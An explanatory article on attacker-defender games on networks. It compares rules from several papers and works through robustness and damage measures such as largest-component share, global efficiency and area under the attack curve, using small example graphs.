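# Attacker-defender games on networks: measuring how well a graph survives repeated attack and repair

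## The problem and the graph terms it needs

An attacker-defender game on a network models a communication network under repeated attack. The attacker destroys some of the network's members or links, the defender repairs what remains, and the two take turns until the network falls apart or the game reaches a set limit. Researchers play such games, mostly in computer simulation, to find out which shapes of network hold together longest. The subject draws on graph theory (the mathematics of objects joined in pairs), network science (the study of large networks in nature and society), and game theory.

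The founding papers were motivated by practical problems. Nagaraja and Anderson (2006), in *The topology of covert conflict*, listed a music-industry body trying to close down a peer-to-peer file-sharing network, where users' machines pass files directly to one another; a police agency trying to break up a terrorist organisation; and medics vaccinating selected people to stop a disease from spreading. In the medical case the "attacker" is a doctor and the network is a web of infectious contacts, so "attacker" and "defender" are not moral judgements. Cartledge and Nelson (2010), in *Analysis of Graphs for Digital Preservation Suitability*, considered long-term storage using web objects, files that carry their own links to other files and exchange messages with them. These objects could outlive the people and institutions that made them. When hosts failed or censors deleted files, the surviving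 objects would have to find new links without an archive to manage them.

Losses in these settings can come in batches, with time to rebuild in between. The rebuilding is often local. Nagaraja and Anderson were interested in networks of thousands or millions of members, too large or too loosely controlled for a central planner to redesign after each attack.

### The terms on a seven-node graph

A graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes. A node represents a member of the network, and an edge represents a direct communication link between two members. For example, a graph could have seven nodes. A, B and C form a triangle, with an edge between each pair, and so do D, E and F. The seventh node, X, connects the triangles through one edge to A and one to D, for a total of eight edges.

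A path is a chain of edges leading from one node to another, and the distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path. The shortest path from C to F goes through A, X and D, so the distance is 4. A graph is connected if every node can reach every other, as in this one. A component is a maximal set of nodes that can reach one another, meaning that no other node could be added. Removing X and its two edges splits the graph into two components, A-B-C and D-E-F.

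A cut is a set of nodes, or of edges, whose removal disconnects the graph. The connectivity number is the size of the smallest cut, written κ for nodes and λ for edges. Both equal 1 in the example, because removing X disconnects the graph, and so does removing the edge between A and X. The two numbers can differ. If X gains edges to B and E, removing X still disconnects the graph, so κ stays at 1, but removing one edge is no longer enough, so λ rises to 2. In general, κ never exceeds λ, and λ never exceeds the smallest number of edges at any node, because an attacker can isolate that node by removing all its edges. A graph in which every pair of nodes shares an edge has no node cut, and by convention its κ is one less than its number of nodes.

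Menger's theorem restates κ in terms of separate paths. If κ is 3, any two members have at least three paths between them that share no intermediate node. An attacker must break all of these paths to separate two members that have no direct link.

κ and λ describe the graph as a whole. An attacker also needs a way to rank individual targets, and three measures recur:

- **Degree** is the number of edges at a node.
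- **Betweenness** is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that run through a given node. An edge has a betweenness too, counted in the same way.
- **Closeness** measures how near a node is to all the others. Cartledge and Nelson use the plain sum of a node's distances, so a low figure marks a central node. Many textbooks use the reciprocal of that sum, which reverses the order.

In the original eight-edge graph the values are as follows.

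| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 9 of 15 pairs | 10 |
| A and D | 3 | 8 of 15 pairs | 11 |
| B, C, E and F | 2 | 0 | 15 |

An attacker who targets the node with the highest degree removes A or D, and four of the remaining six nodes stay connected. An attacker who targets the node with the highest betweenness or closeness removes X, and no more than three stay connected. X is the better choice but takes more information to find, because betweenness and closeness require a map of the entire network, while anyone in contact with a node can count its edges. Cartledge and Nelson therefore call degree a local measure and the other two global.

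### Three families of graph

Most of the experiments use graphs built by one of three standard recipes.

The oldest model is the random graph of the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi. It has a fixed number of nodes and joins each pair with the same probability p. Most nodes have a degree close to the average, and the chance of a degree far above it shrinks exponentially. The graph therefore lacks hubs, nodes with many times more edges than most, so no target is worth much more to an attacker than another. The graph may also be disconnected. At an average degree of 4, about 2 percent of nodes have no edges and another 7 percent have only one. Cartledge and Nelson checked that each of their graphs was connected before starting a game.

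Power-law graphs, which many papers call scale-free, have hubs. In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert reported that in several large networks, the proportion of nodes with degree k falls roughly as k raised to a power between −2.1 and −4. These networks included the World Wide Web, film actors who had appeared together, and citations between scientific papers. A power law allows hubs, which exponential decay would make practically impossible.

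Their recipe has two ingredients, growth and preferential attachment. Start with a few nodes and add new ones one at a time, each bringing m edges. A new node attaches to an existing node i with probability

Π(i) = kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ,

where kᵢ is the degree of node i and the sum runs over all existing nodes. A node with twice the edges is twice as likely to gain the next one. In the long run the proportion of nodes with degree k approaches 2m²/k³, so doubling the degree makes a node eight times rarer. The hubs are mostly the oldest nodes. At step t a node that joined at step tᵢ has about m√(t/tᵢ) edges, which gives a node from step 10 ten times as many as a node from step 1,000. Barabási and Albert also tried each ingredient without the other. Growth without preference produced an exponential distribution with no hubs. Preference without growth produced a power law only at first, and the graph went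 on filling up with edges until every node was linked to every other. For an attacker the hubs are the obvious targets. If m is 1 and growth starts from a single node there is a further weakness, because the graph is then a tree, with exactly one path between any two nodes, and the loss of any edge disconnects it.

Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz published their method for building small-world graphs in 1998. It starts with a ring in which each node is joined to its nearest and next-nearest neighbours on both sides. Each edge then has probability p of having one end moved to a randomly chosen node. Distances are long at p = 0, when the ring is unchanged, and the graph is close to random at p = 1. In between, a few long-range shortcuts make distances short while most neighbours of a node remain neighbours of each other. Degrees vary little. In Cartledge and Nelson's thousand-node examples,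 they stayed within about 4 of the average, versus about 10 for a comparable random graph. Ranking targets by degree is therefore of little use, but Nagaraja and Anderson point out that an attacker can still rank them by betweenness.

### Random failure and targeted attack

This line of research began in 2000 with *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, in which Albert, Jeong and Barabási built a random graph and a power-law graph, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges. They removed nodes either at random, to imitate breakdowns, or in decreasing order of degree, to imitate an informed attack. After each removal they measured the average distance between the remaining nodes.

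In the random graph, distances grew steadily as nodes were removed, and it made no substantial difference whether the removals were random or targeted the best-connected nodes. In the power-law graph, removing a random 5 percent of the nodes left the average distance unchanged, but removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. This is because most nodes in a power-law graph have few edges, so a random failure nearly always hits a node that few paths depend on, while an informed attacker removes the nodes that most paths run through. In a small example with 130 nodes in each graph, the five best-connected nodes directly reached 27 percent of the random graph and more than 60 percent of the power-law graph.

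They found the same pattern on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a separately run network. Randomly removing 2.5 percent of the nodes had no effect on distances, but removing the most connected 2.5 percent more than tripled them. Targeted removal broke up the largest component once about 3 percent of the nodes were gone. In their later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási reported that randomly removing as many as 60 percent of the nodes left distances on this map unaffected.

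The review also sets out the theory behind the contrast. A random graph with average degree ⟨k⟩ loses its giant component, the one that holds a sizeable share of all nodes, when random failures have removed a fraction

f = 1 − 1/⟨k⟩

of the nodes. For an average degree of 4 that is three quarters. For a power-law graph whose exponent is below 3 in size, the corresponding fraction approaches 1 as the network grows, so a very large network of this kind practically never breaks up by accident.

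Break-up in this sense happens much later than disconnection. A graph becomes disconnected as soon as one node is cut off from the rest. In a random graph with many single-edge nodes, that can happen after a handful of removals, long before the giant component breaks up. Albert and colleagues studied the collapse of the largest component, but some of the later games end at the first disconnection, so a graph can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

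*Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2024) still describes networks with hubs as "robust-yet-fragile", but how fragile they are varies a good deal. In his textbook *Network Science*, Barabási estimates break-up points for ten real networks. An email network survives the random loss of up to 92 percent of its nodes but only 4 percent under targeted attack. For a network of citations between papers, the figures are 96 and 76 percent, probably because it has so many edges per node that the remaining nodes hold together without the hubs. For the Internet under attack, he estimates 16 percent, compared with 3 percent in the earlier study, but he uses a far larger map, of individual routers. The gap between random failure and attack is well supported, but each threshold applies only to the map used to estimate it.

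### From one strike to a repeated game

In all of this work the network is passive. The experimenter removes nodes and records the damage, and nobody replaces what was lost. Nagaraja and Anderson described this as a single-round game and thought it a fair model of some situations, such as a conventional war in which one side wants to know how much effort it would take to destroy the other's communications. It does not fit file sharing or insurgency, where a network that loses its hubs may have recruited new members and rearranged its links before the next attack, leaving the attacker to face a different graph.

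The seven-node graph shows how much this can change. It does very badly against a single strike, since κ is 1 and losing X splits it in half. In the repeated game, the defender adds one edge per turn, starting before the first attack, and the attacker removes one node per turn. The defender links B to E. The attacker removes X, but the new edge keeps the two triangles connected. The defender then links A to D, after which no single loss can disconnect the remaining six nodes, so κ has risen from 1 to 2.

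Repair can also fail for reasons that a single attack would not reveal. The defender may not know where a new edge is needed, and members on either side of a split may have no way to find each other again. New recruits who attach preferentially to well-connected nodes create new hubs for the attacker to target, and Nagaraja and Anderson found that replacing lost members delayed collapse only slightly. They suggested that the failure of such obvious defences might explain why nobody had published a study of how a network could defend itself since the 2000 result. They borrowed an approach from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games, letting attack and recovery alternate over many rounds so that they could test each attack strategy against each defence.

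A repeated game measures two properties that people often confuse. Robustness is a network's ability to keep working while some of its parts are missing, before any repair. Resilience is its ability to recover from damage through repair. Cartledge and Nelson insist on this distinction and build their game around it, with the attacker's turn testing robustness and the repair turn testing resilience. They add that a resilient graph may in a sense become more robust as it recovers, as the seven-node graph did when it gained its second new edge. Other papers use the terms more loosely. The review article *The Many Faces of Resilience* gives the common definition of resilience as the ability to resist stress and recover from faults, which covers both properties. A paper may therefore report a high "resilience" score for a network that was hard to break without testing whether it could be repaired.

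## The rules of the game: turns, budgets and how it ends

The results of a repeated game on two graphs are comparable only if the rules are the same for both. Researchers have to decide who moves first, what each side may do in a turn and when play stops, and their choices have differed.

Trehan (2012), in *Self-healing systems and virtual structures*, writes the game as a sequence of graphs, in a notation that also suits the other versions. Play starts from a graph G₀. In round t the attacker takes the graph from the end of the previous round, Gₜ₋₁, and removes something from it, which leaves a damaged graph Hₜ. The defender then repairs Hₜ, and the result is Gₜ, the graph that the attacker faces next:

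G₀ → H₁ → G₁ → H₂ → G₂ → …

A budget limits each player's moves in a round. The attacker may remove up to k_a nodes or edges to turn Gₜ₋₁ into Hₜ, and removing a node also removes all its edges. The defender may then add up to k_d nodes or edges to turn Hₜ into Gₜ. In Trehan's model, the attacker acts on one node per round, and the defender adds only edges between surviving nodes.

The game also needs an objective and a stopping rule. In the simplest version, the attacker has T rounds to disconnect the graph. The attacker wins in the first round t in which Hₜ is disconnected, and the defender wins if H₁ to H_T are all connected. The number of rounds a graph lasts can then serve as its score. The game in *Connectivity Games over Dynamic Networks* (2011) has no round limit. Its players, Destructor and Constructor, take turns changing the network, and Constructor's goal is either to keep the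 network connected forever or to make an initially disconnected network connected at some point. A simulation has to stop at some round T, so if a graph is still connected then, we know only that it lasts at least T rounds.

### Cartledge and Nelson's five rules

Cartledge and Nelson call their attacker Mallory and their defender Alice, two stock names from cryptography. Alice wants to be able to send a message across the graph to a third party, Bob, and Mallory wants to stop her. They play by five rules:

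1. Mallory has no influence on how the graph is built.
2. Mallory chooses one attack profile, a fixed rule for picking targets, and keeps to it for the whole game.
3. The number or percentage of nodes or edges that Mallory can remove per turn stays the same throughout.
4. The number or percentage that Alice can restore per turn also stays the same.
5. Play stops if the graph is disconnected at the end of Mallory's turn, or when the turns run out. Mallory wins if the graph is then disconnected. Otherwise Alice wins.

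The first two rules make the result easy to interpret. The starting graph is used exactly as its recipe produces it, and all attacks follow a single profile, so each game tests one kind of graph against one kind of attack. However, this makes the attacker less flexible than a real one, who could attack hubs first and switch to bridges between groups later.

Rules 3 and 4 allow either a number or a percentage, and the difference between them matters more as a graph shrinks. Without repair, an attacker who removes 100 nodes per turn destroys a 1,000-node graph in ten turns, while one who removes 10 percent of the surviving nodes per turn leaves about 349 after the same ten turns. In Cartledge and Nelson's simulations, Mallory had 100 "shots" per turn at a graph of 1,000 nodes. For the three standard families of graph, Alice revived 10 percent of the nodes, and 90 percent of their attempts to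 form links succeeded. The failed attempts represented hosts that were down and connections that timed out.

The balance between the budgets can decide the outcome of a game regardless of the graph's shape. If Mallory removes k_a nodes per round and Alice restores a smaller number, k_d, a graph of n nodes has none left after about n/(k_a − k_d) rounds. Cartledge and Nelson likewise conclude that a graph must eventually be destroyed if the attacker can remove more than the defender restores. Games therefore test the effect of shape most fairly when the budgets are nearly equal or the game is short.

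Under rule 5, the check comes after Mallory's turn, so Alice never gets to repair a split. She can only act preventively, by rebuilding spare links while the graph is still connected. The game therefore tests recovery from losses but not from disconnection.

Cartledge and Nelson count a graph with a single node as connected, so an attacker who keeps removing the end node of a path will reduce it to one node without ever winning. Games played with some of their weaker attack profiles, which remove nodes at the periphery, can end this way.

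In a companion paper, *Connectivity Damage to a Graph by the Removal of an Edge*, Cartledge and Nelson (2011) question the attacker's objective. They argue that a disconnected graph may still mostly function, and that an attacker would probably want to do more damage than just splitting it. They sketch a game in which the attacker has a number of "bullets" per turn and aims each where it will do the most damage, after which the graph gets the same number of repairs. The sample game in their 2010 paper seems closer to this idea than to rule 5. It runs for ten rounds of highest-degree attacks on a power-law graph, although in their main tests such a graph disconnected at the first removal. Either the sample graph had more edges, or they let play continue to show how damage built up.

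### Recruits, rewiring and the price of an edge

Nagaraja and Anderson divide the defender's turn in two, so each round consists of attack, replenishment and adaptation. The attacker first destroys a set number of nodes. The network then recruits new nodes, which form links. Finally, nodes may rewire links within their own component according to the defence strategy. The strategy applies only to this last phase, since new nodes cannot follow a plan before they have joined. One new node replaces each lost one, so the network stays the same size and only its shape changes.

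The defender also adapts the graph once before the first attack. This move can decide a game, as it did on the seven-node graph, which would otherwise have split at the first attack.

Nagaraja and Anderson continue the game after the network first splits, tracking the size of the largest component from round to round. They score attacks and defences by the budget the attacker needs to disrupt the network, instead of by how long the network survives. An attack is more efficient if it needs a smaller budget against a given defence, and a defence is more efficient if it forces the attacker to use a larger one.

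Kim and Anderson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Robustness of Networks*, object that the older model limits the number of new nodes but lets each have as many links as the defender's strategy calls for. In their version, the defender adds k_d nodes per round, each linked to exactly m different existing nodes, and may not rewire anything. They rule out rewiring because moving an edge amounts to destroying one and building another, which can be expensive in a wired network. They set m to the average degree of the graph times a weight w, rounded to a whole number, and vary w from 0.5 to 1.5. At w = 1 and k_a = k_d, attacker and defender handle roughly the same number of edges. The match is only rough because an attacker who targets hubs removes more edges per node than the average.

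They also assume that the defender does not know which nodes and edges have disappeared. With equal budgets, a defender who knew could put everything back, leaving little to study.

| | Cartledge and Nelson | Nagaraja and Anderson | Kim and Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move | Attack | Adaptation | Attack |
| Repair | Reactivated nodes try to form links | New nodes, then rewiring | New nodes only |
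| Limit on new edges | Some attempts fail | None | m per new node |
| After a split | Game over | Play goes on | Play goes on |
| Score | Turns survived | Largest component, or budget needed | Largest component after a set number of rounds |

Differences like these make it risky to compare figures across papers. The same difficulty affects research on attack alone, known as network dismantling, which lacked a common basis for comparison, including a uniform statement of the problem. In response, *NetBreaker* (2026) introduced a benchmark that runs 30 dismantling methods and variants on 185 real networks.

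### A ring of six nodes

A small example shows the exact effect of each rule. Six nodes form a ring, each linked to its two neighbors. Each turn, Mallory removes a node with the highest degree, choosing at random if several tie, and Alice adds a node and links it to two of the survivors. In Kim and Anderson's notation, k_a = k_d = 1 and m = 2. Since the average degree of a ring is 2, w = 1.

All six nodes have degree 2, so it makes no difference which one Mallory removes first. Removing it leaves a path of five nodes, which we can number 1 to 5 from end to end. The path is connected, so play continues and Alice adds her node. She can attach it to any of ten pairs of nodes.

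| Alice links the new node to | Mallory then removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | Any node (all tie) | A path of five |
| 1 and 2, or 4 and 5 | 2, or 4 | Pieces of 2 and 3 |
| 1 and 3, or 3 and 5 | 3 | Pieces of 2 and 3 |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 5 | 4, or 2 | Pieces of 1 and 4 |
| 2 and 3, or 3 and 4 | Either of the two (tie) | Pieces of 2 and 3, or of 1 and 4 |
| 2 and 4 | Either of the two (tie) | Pieces of 1 and 4 |

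If Alice connects the new node to the two ends of the path, she restores the ring. Mallory can then only produce another path of five, so Alice can repeat this repair forever. Any other choice loses on Mallory's next turn. All ten options use the same amount of her budget and produce a graph with six nodes and six edges, but the ring is the only such graph that stays connected after losing any one node.

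If Alice, the defender, picks two attachment points at random, she gets the right pair one time in ten. So Mallory, the attacker, wins on the second attack turn in 90 percent of games, and the average game lasts about 2.1 attack turns. The chance that Alice is still playing after Mallory's tenth turn is one in a billion.

Raising the attacker's budget to k_a = 2 ends the game before Alice can move, provided Mallory counts edges again after each removal. A ring has κ = 2, and removing any two nodes that are not neighbours disconnects it. The first removal leaves a path of five nodes. Only the three inner nodes still have degree 2, so the highest-degree rule selects one of them and splits the path. If Mallory ranks the nodes only once per turn, all six tie, and two times in five he will pick neighbours and leave a connected path of four.

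Alice's position at k_a = 2 is much better if the check for disconnection comes after her turn. Suppose Mallory removes two nodes that are not neighbours, and Alice can add two nodes and see both fragments. She can then restore her ring by placing one new node in each gap. Kim and Anderson's rules allow a new node to link separate components, but Nagaraja and Anderson assume that the two halves of a split network cannot find each other again.

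With free rewiring, the careless defender could restore the ring in all nine losing cases by moving one or both of the new node's edges to the ends of the path. Nagaraja and Anderson's rules therefore allow the defender to correct a bad attachment before the next attack, provided the adaptation strategy involves finding those ends, but Kim and Anderson's rules do not allow this correction. An opening adaptation would not help Alice here, because the ring is already the best arrangement of its six edges.

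The odds also depend on what counts as a split. Nagaraja and Anderson's attacker has to divide the network into two or more "nontrivial" components. If a single stranded node doesn't qualify, several of Mallory's wins no longer count, and his second turn against random attachment succeeds in half of all games, down from 90 percent.

### Game or simulation

Mallory and Alice make no decisions once play begins. Apart from random draws, Mallory's profile determines each target and Alice's repair rule determines each new link. In that sense a single match is a simulation, and its result does not show how well either side could have played.

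*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives the standard definition of a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each to choose from, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the opponent is doing. In an equilibrium, both sides play best responses, so neither gains by changing strategy alone. When a game is too complicated to write down, researchers can simulate each combination of a few chosen strategies and enter the average results in a table, which Wellman and colleagues call an empirical game.

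The six-node ring is small enough that we can fill in such a table by hand. Each entry is the chance that Mallory's second removal disconnects the graph, counting an isolated node as a disconnection.

| | Mallory removes a random node | Mallory removes a highest-degree node |
|---|---|---|
| Alice links to the two ends | 0 | 0 |
| Alice links to two random nodes | 1/3 | 9/10 |

Linking to the ends is Alice's best response to both attacks. If she repairs at random, Mallory does far better by targeting the highest-degree nodes, but if she links to the ends, he gets nothing from either attack. Linking to the ends and targeting degree therefore form an equilibrium of this table. A match between random repair and highest-degree attack gives only the bottom right entry, where Alice could do much better by changing her rule.

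An empirical game can differ from the game it stands for, as Wellman and colleagues point out, because it covers only the strategies somebody thought to include and its simulated payoffs carry sampling error. Nagaraja and Anderson dealt with the limited set of strategies by adding to it as they went. They began with a known attack, looked for a defence that resisted it, then looked for an attack that beat the best defence, and so on. They describe this as evolutionary game theory, although they selected the strategies themselves. They also warned that the process might never settle, since each attack and defence could have its own specialised counter.

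If only one side follows a fixed rule, the other faces an ordinary optimisation problem. *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) gives a simple example, a one-shot game in which the defender has k controllers, each protecting the component it is in. Against a known attack, the best defence is to put one controller in each of the k largest components that remain, and a computer can find these in time proportional to the size of the graph.

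In *Dynamic Resilient Network Games with Applications to Multi-Agent Consensus* (Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2020), an attacker jams communication links and a defender restores some of them. Each player chooses its actions by weighing the effect on connectivity against the cost of acting, and draws on a store of energy that recharges over time rather than a fixed budget per turn. The original graph returns as soon as the jamming stops, so only the players' remaining energy carries over to the next round. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Strategic Design of Secure and Resilient Infrastructure* (Chen, Touati and Zhu, 2019) uses three stages, with protection before the attack and recovery after it, and both players incur a cost for each link they create or remove.

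A repair rule can also have a guarantee that holds however the attacker chooses targets. DASH, a rule in *Algorithms for Self-Healing Networks* (2013), adds edges among the neighbours of each deleted node. It provably keeps the network connected through any sequence of deletions, even if the attacker eventually deletes every node, and it never raises a node's degree by more than 2 log n, where n is the starting number of nodes. Alice's repair of the ring has the same type of guarantee, because deleting any single node leaves a ring connected. Surviving 100 rounds against one attack profile is much weaker evidence, because an attacker with a different profile might have won in two rounds.

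## How damage and robustness are measured

A repeated game needs a score at the end, and often after every move. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores, and Artime and colleagues found no general agreement on how to measure a network's health or on when an attack has succeeded. The choice matters because different scores can rank the same graphs differently.

Three graphs of ten nodes show some of the differences. In the "9 + 1" graph, nine nodes form one component and the tenth is alone. The "5 + 5" graph has two components of five nodes each. In both graphs, every pair of nodes in the same component is joined by an edge. The third is a path, with ten nodes in a line joined by nine edges.

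### Counting who can still communicate

The simplest score is whether the graph is connected. The path passes, while the graphs split into 9 + 1 and 5 + 5 nodes both fail. This score suits a network in which any loss of contact is a failure, but it does not distinguish a thousand-node network with one node cut off from one that has broken up completely.

The most common alternative is the share of nodes in the largest component,

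S = n_max / n,

where n_max is the size of that component and n is the number of nodes. Damage is then 1 − S, the definition Cartledge and Nelson used in their 2010 paper. S is 0.9 for 9 + 1 and 0.5 for 5 + 5, so the damage is 0.1 and 0.5.

S measures only the largest component. If one half of the 5 + 5 graph broke up into five single nodes, S would still be 0.5. S also depends on whether n includes destroyed nodes. If a network loses 400 of its 1,000 nodes and the rest stay connected, S is 1 when n is the number of surviving nodes and 0.6 when n is the original number. There is also no standard value at which a network counts as collapsed. Artime and colleagues list thresholds of 1, 10, 18 and 80 percent of the original size.

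A third score counts the pairs of nodes that can still communicate. If the components have sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the share of such pairs is

r = Σᵢ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / n(n − 1).

Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, use the term reachability for r, the fraction of node pairs that can communicate. Ten nodes form 45 pairs. In the 9 + 1 graph, 36 of these pairs can communicate, so r is 0.80. In the 5 + 5 graph, 20 can, so r is 0.44. If one half of the 5 + 5 graph broke up into single nodes, r would fall because only 10 pairs could still communicate, but S would stay the same.

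The path gets the maximum on all three scores, although removing any one of its eight inner nodes would split it. Messages also have to travel much further along it.

### Average inverse path length

The average inverse path length, also called global efficiency, takes distance into account:

E = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ 1/d(v, w).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different nodes, and d(v, w) is the distance from v to w. Two nodes that share an edge contribute 1, and two nodes at distance 4 contribute 1/4. If no path joins two nodes, their distance is infinite and they contribute 0, so the formula still works on a disconnected graph, where an ordinary average of distances would be infinite.

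In the two split graphs, every pair of nodes that can reach each other is at distance 1, so E equals r (0.80 and 0.44). The path is connected, but its E is only 0.43, slightly below that of the graph split into two halves, because E measures both whether nodes can reach each other and how quickly.

Schwarze and colleagues also note that some researchers calculate E only within the largest component, which would give both split graphs a perfect score of 1. They add that the formula assumes messages take the shortest route, which may be unrealistic when members do not know the whole network.

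### Cartledge and Nelson's damage metric

In their 2011 paper, Cartledge and Nelson wanted a single number for the damage to a graph, whether or not it was connected. They set four requirements:

1. Different ways of breaking up should give different values.
2. Enlarging the graph and all its fragments by the same factor should leave the value unchanged.
3. Calculating the value should not require knowledge of the graph in an earlier state.
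4. The value should have no units.

They began with the measures from the 2000 study by Albert, Jeong and Barabási, which were S and the average size s of the other fragments:

s = (n − n_max) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of components. For a connected graph m is 1, so s requires division by zero. For a disconnected graph s bears little relation to the damage. It is 1 if ten single nodes have broken off a component of 90, and also 1 if all 100 nodes are isolated. S fails the first requirement, since it is 50 percent for a graph in two halves and for one with a component of 50 and ten fragments of 5. Cartledge and Nelson tried combining S and s in means, ratios and powers, but the results rose and fell as the damage increased.

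They turned instead to a ratio of average inverse path lengths:

Damage(G) = 1 − E(G_fragmented) / E(G_unfragmented).

G_fragmented is the graph as the attacker left it. G_unfragmented is an artificial connected graph with the same nodes, built by adding an edge between the highest-betweenness nodes of the two largest fragments and repeating until everything is connected. In the paper's appendix, the added edges join the highest-degree nodes instead. The damage is 0 if the graph was never split and 1 if no edges remain.

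For 5 + 5, the added edge connects 25 pairs of nodes across the halves, one at distance 1, eight at distance 2 and sixteen at distance 3. Their inverse distances add up to 10.33, and pairs within the halves contribute another 20, so the damage is 1 − 20/30.33, or 0.34. For 9 + 1, the damage is 1 − 36/41, or 0.12. The path has a damage of 0, so the ratio avoids the odd ranking that the path received under E.

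Cartledge and Nelson tested the metric on fourteen ways of dividing 100 nodes, which they ordered by intuition from least to most damaged. A script built both the fragments and the connected graph using one of the three standard recipes. The table shows ten of the cases and, for each, the share of pairs that can no longer communicate, 1 − r, which depends only on fragment sizes.

| Fragments | s | 1 − r | Damage, random | Damage, small-world | Damage, power-law |
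|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 + 10 | 10 | 0.182 | 0.181 | 0.106 | 0.140 |
| 90 + ten of 1 | 1 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| 80 + ten of 2 | 2 | 0.360 | 0.357 | 0.265 | 0.308 |
| 50 + 50 | 50 | 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.275 | 0.387 |
| 50 + 40 + 10 | 25 | 0.586 | 0.585 | 0.345 | 0.459 |
| 50 + ten of 5 | 5 | 0.732 | 0.733 | 0.573 | 0.638 |
| Five of 20 | 20 | 0.808 | 0.803 | 0.536 | 0.658 |
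| Ten of 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.712 | 0.807 |
| 100 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The metric does much better than s, but for random graphs it is almost the same as 1 − r, differing by no more than 0.005 in any of the fourteen cases. Counting pairs would have given nearly the same answer with much less computation, since it requires only the component sizes. Cartledge and Nelson had to limit their tests on larger graphs because the time to find all shortest paths can grow with the cube of the number of nodes.

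In small-world and power-law graphs, the damage is lower than 1 − r because distances are shorter within a small fragment than in the whole graph, which partly offsets the lost connections. This can rank the cases in the wrong order. In the small-world graph, damage is 0.573 for "50 + ten of 5" but 0.536 for "five of 20", which was supposed to be worse. The second requirement also holds only roughly. When Cartledge and Nelson enlarged the small-world graph that was split into two halves, its damage went from 0.275 at 100 nodes to 0.194 at 200 and 0.350 at 800.

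They were also puzzled that damage in the most fragmented case no longer reached 1 in larger graphs, and suggested rounding errors. More likely, enlarging the case tenfold turned 100 single nodes into 100 groups of ten, whose members can still communicate with each other. The share of pairs cut off is then 0.991, exactly the damage they recorded for random graphs.

The formula's main weakness for a repeated game is that it measures only fragmentation. The artificial graph contains only the surviving nodes, so a network that has lost half its nodes but is still connected has damage of 0. Cartledge and Nelson's trial of node removals seems to use a different baseline, since it shows damage of 0.12 after the loss of one peripheral node, which cannot have split the graph. Their third requirement makes sense for someone who finds a network after an attack, but in a simulation the earlier graphs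 are recorded, so the experimenter can compare the damaged graph with the original.

### Removals, rounds and budgets

Another approach is to fix the amount of damage and measure the effort needed to cause it. The most direct measure is the number of removals needed to disconnect the graph. If the attacker chooses perfectly and the defender never repairs, this number is the node connectivity κ or the edge connectivity λ. An attacker following a fixed profile needs at least as many removals and often more.

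In a repeated game, robustness is usually measured by the number of rounds until the graph disconnects, which is coarser than counting individual removals. If an attacker removes 100 nodes per turn, a graph that splits at the first removal and one that splits at the hundredth both disconnect in the first round. Both counts also have the same weakness as the connected-or-not test, since a single stranded node can end the game.

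The third version is the smallest budget with which a given attack succeeds, the basis of Nagaraja and Anderson's comparisons. It can be written as

k* = the smallest k_a for which the attacker wins within T rounds.

This puts attacks and defences on one scale, but each k* applies only to a particular attack, repair rule, number of rounds and definition of winning. If the outcome depends on chance, the experimenter must also decide how often the attack has to succeed. A larger budget does not always help the attacker. Removing the middle node of a three-node path disconnects it, but removing the middle and one end leaves a single node, which counts as connected under Cartledge and Nelson's rules.

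### The area under the curve

All of these effort scores depend on a single moment, when the network crosses some line. Schneider and colleagues proposed a score that uses the whole course of an attack. The experimenter removes all N nodes one at a time, records the size of the largest component after each removal, and averages the results:

R = (1/N) Σ n_max(i)/N, for i = 0 to N − 1,

where n_max(i) is the size of the largest component after i removals. Apart from the scale, this is the area under a curve of largest-component size. R cannot be much above 0.5, because even if the survivors never split, their number falls steadily to zero.

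On the seven-node graph of two triangles joined through X, an attacker who always removes the node with the highest degree shrinks the largest component from 7 nodes to 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. These sizes, including the initial 7, sum to 18, so R = 18/49, or 0.37. An attacker who removes the node with the highest betweenness, using degree to break ties, shrinks it from 7 to 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so R = 19/49, or 0.39. The betweenness attack does more damage with its first removal but slightly less over the whole sequence. Which attack is better therefore depends on how long the attacker can continue. Artime and colleagues also note that attackers' goals can conflict.

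Lou, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Structural Robustness of Complex Networks*, favour scores based on simulated attacks because such scores have a clear meaning and can differ from one attack to another. They also describe two choices that affect the result. The first is whether to divide n_max(i) by N or by the number of survivors, N − i. Dividing by N − i gives more weight to the late stages, when there is little left to measure. The second is when to stop. They argue that measurements after a network has broken down are meaningless, and they stop when the number of components peaks.

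They compared the two stopping rules on ten kinds of graph with 1,000 nodes each, under a highest-degree attack. Measured by the share of communicating pairs, the preferential-attachment graph ranked eighth when they continued to the end and first when they stopped at the peak. This may be partly because the graph reached its peak after 782 removals, earlier than most of the others, so its average left out more of the low values at the end. A high rank obtained this way is weak evidence of robustness.

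### Spectral scores

Simulating attacks takes time, and researchers have looked for scores that they can calculate from the intact graph. Many of these are spectral, meaning that they use the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the graph. The best known is algebraic connectivity, a. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix, which has the degrees of the nodes on its diagonal, −1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge, and 0 elsewhere. It is positive only if the graph is connected, and Schwarze and colleagues give its relation to the connectivity numbers:

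2λ(1 − cos(π/N)) ≤ a ≤ κ.

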